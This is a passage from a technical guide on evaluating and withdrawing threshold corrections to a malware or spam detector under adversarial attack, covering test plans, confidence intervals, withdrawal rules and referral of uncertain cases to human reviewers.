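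Labelled spot checks measure detection directly. Before deploying a new threshold, the operator can run a stored set of malicious inputs through the corrected detector. A set of 50 is enough to reveal the kind of collapse Shire and Kim found, since a detector that normally catches 40% of such inputs would go from about 20 detections to about one. Distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from one of 35% takes many hundreds of inputs. Stored inputs are also weak evidence of how well the detector catches new kinds of attack, and an attacker who knows them can make sure the detector still catches them. Shire and Kim did not test their own stored set against attackers who knew its contents. Newly labelled inputs from live traffic are harder to anticipate, but arrive later.

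### A test plan

The operator should fit the correction to files from early in a campaign and fix every setting, including the threshold and any reversal intervals, before testing it on later files. The later files should come from different originals, so that near-copies do not inflate the results. Brückner and Scheffer also split their data by date, drawing training messages from the oldest 4,000 emails in each collection and testing on the rest. The test data should include ordinary traffic too, because the correction will still be in place when the campaign fades.

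Echauz and colleagues allowed their byte-appending attack about 1,000 attempts per file against the original model, but report no attack on the corrected detector. A more informative test would repeat the attack with full knowledge of the remapping function and threshold, and stop only when the corrected decision changed. The attack should look for passing scores on both sides of every reversed interval, because one that only pushes scores down would miss the passing scores between 0 and 2.597 in the one-dimensional model.

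The operator should run the same test on the uncorrected detector, with the same files and the same limit on attempts, since attackers can evade it too. The comparison should cover both the effort required and the final detection rates. A correction that attackers can eventually defeat may still be worthwhile if it makes each evasive file much harder to produce. The test should also include corrupting the reference. Shire and Kim tried corrupting shares of it from 0.1% to 25%, which shows where detection begins to fail.

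Results should be reported separately for each type of attack. Dalvi and colleagues' new filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, but 164 when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. Averaging the two would describe future performance only if spammers kept using both attacks in the same proportions, and they are more likely to switch to synonyms. The worst result is therefore a better guide to how the filter will perform after spammers respond.

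Every rate also needs a confidence interval. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A false-positive rate of 1% is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points when measured on 1,000 benign inputs, and by about 0.2 when measured on 10,000. When there are as few as ten false alarms, an exact binomial interval is better. For ten false alarms in 1,000 inputs, it runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

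Running both detectors on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that among 300 malicious files, the corrected detector catches 40 that the original missed and misses 15 that the original caught. The improvement is 25 files, or 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Testing each detector on a different set of 300 files would give a standard error of about 4 points.

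These formulas treat every input as independent, but a campaign may contain thousands of variants of a few original files. Resampling whole families of variants rather than single files gives a more realistic interval, though it may still be unreliable when there are few families or when they overlap. Shire and Kim resampled whole model updates this way and warn that their intervals may not have the stated 95% coverage because some updates share a model.

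### When to withdraw the correction

While a correction is active, the detector should also record the decision it would have made without the correction. Only inputs on which the two decisions differ show whether the correction helps, so the operator should use most of the available labels on a random sample of those inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the correction helps when it is right on more than half of them. Otherwise, the operator should weight each error by the harm it causes.

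Because a correction left on in normal conditions does harm, the operator should not wait for conclusive evidence before removing it. The operator could label 30 cases a day in which the original and corrected decisions differ, and withdraw the correction if the original decision was right in at least half of them on two consecutive days. If the correction is right in 60% of such cases, any given pair of consecutive days has about a 3% chance of leading to a mistaken withdrawal. If it is right in only 40%, the chance of withdrawal after the first two days is about 82%.

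Labels that take three days to arrive describe traffic from three days ago, so every correction should have an expiry date and be renewed only on fresh evidence. Evidence that the reference data are corrupted is a reason to immediately withdraw any correction fitted to those data and return to the last threshold fitted to verified data.

### When to retrain or refer cases to people

Withdrawing the correction is not enough if the original detector is also failing. Retraining is the better option when analysts can easily tell malicious files from benign ones with the same score. It is necessary when no rule based on the score can reach the required detection rate at an acceptable false-positive rate and no other source of information is available.

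If labelling and refitting take three days and attackers change their files every day, each correction will be out of date before the operator deploys it. Refitting more often does not help when labelling causes the delay. An operator who finds that successive corrections undo each other, as in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, should look for features that attackers cannot change so easily and retrain the network to use them. Until the new model is ready, the operator can use whichever rule did best against attackers who knew about it.

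People can decide some of the cases that the score leaves uncertain, because an analyst can examine the whole file. In the symmetrical campaign, about 8% of inputs have a probability of malice between 0.4 and 0.6 after correction, or about 8,200 reviews a day if 100,000 inputs arrive daily. The corrected rule would get about 3,700 of those wrong, so careful reviewers could prevent many errors, but few organisations could review so many files. A smaller team would have to restrict referrals to cases where an error would be especially harmful, such as a file about to run on a hospital's main server. Attackers who know about the review queue can flood it with uncertain files, so the team would also need to limit referrals from each sender and set a safe default, such as quarantine, for files still waiting.
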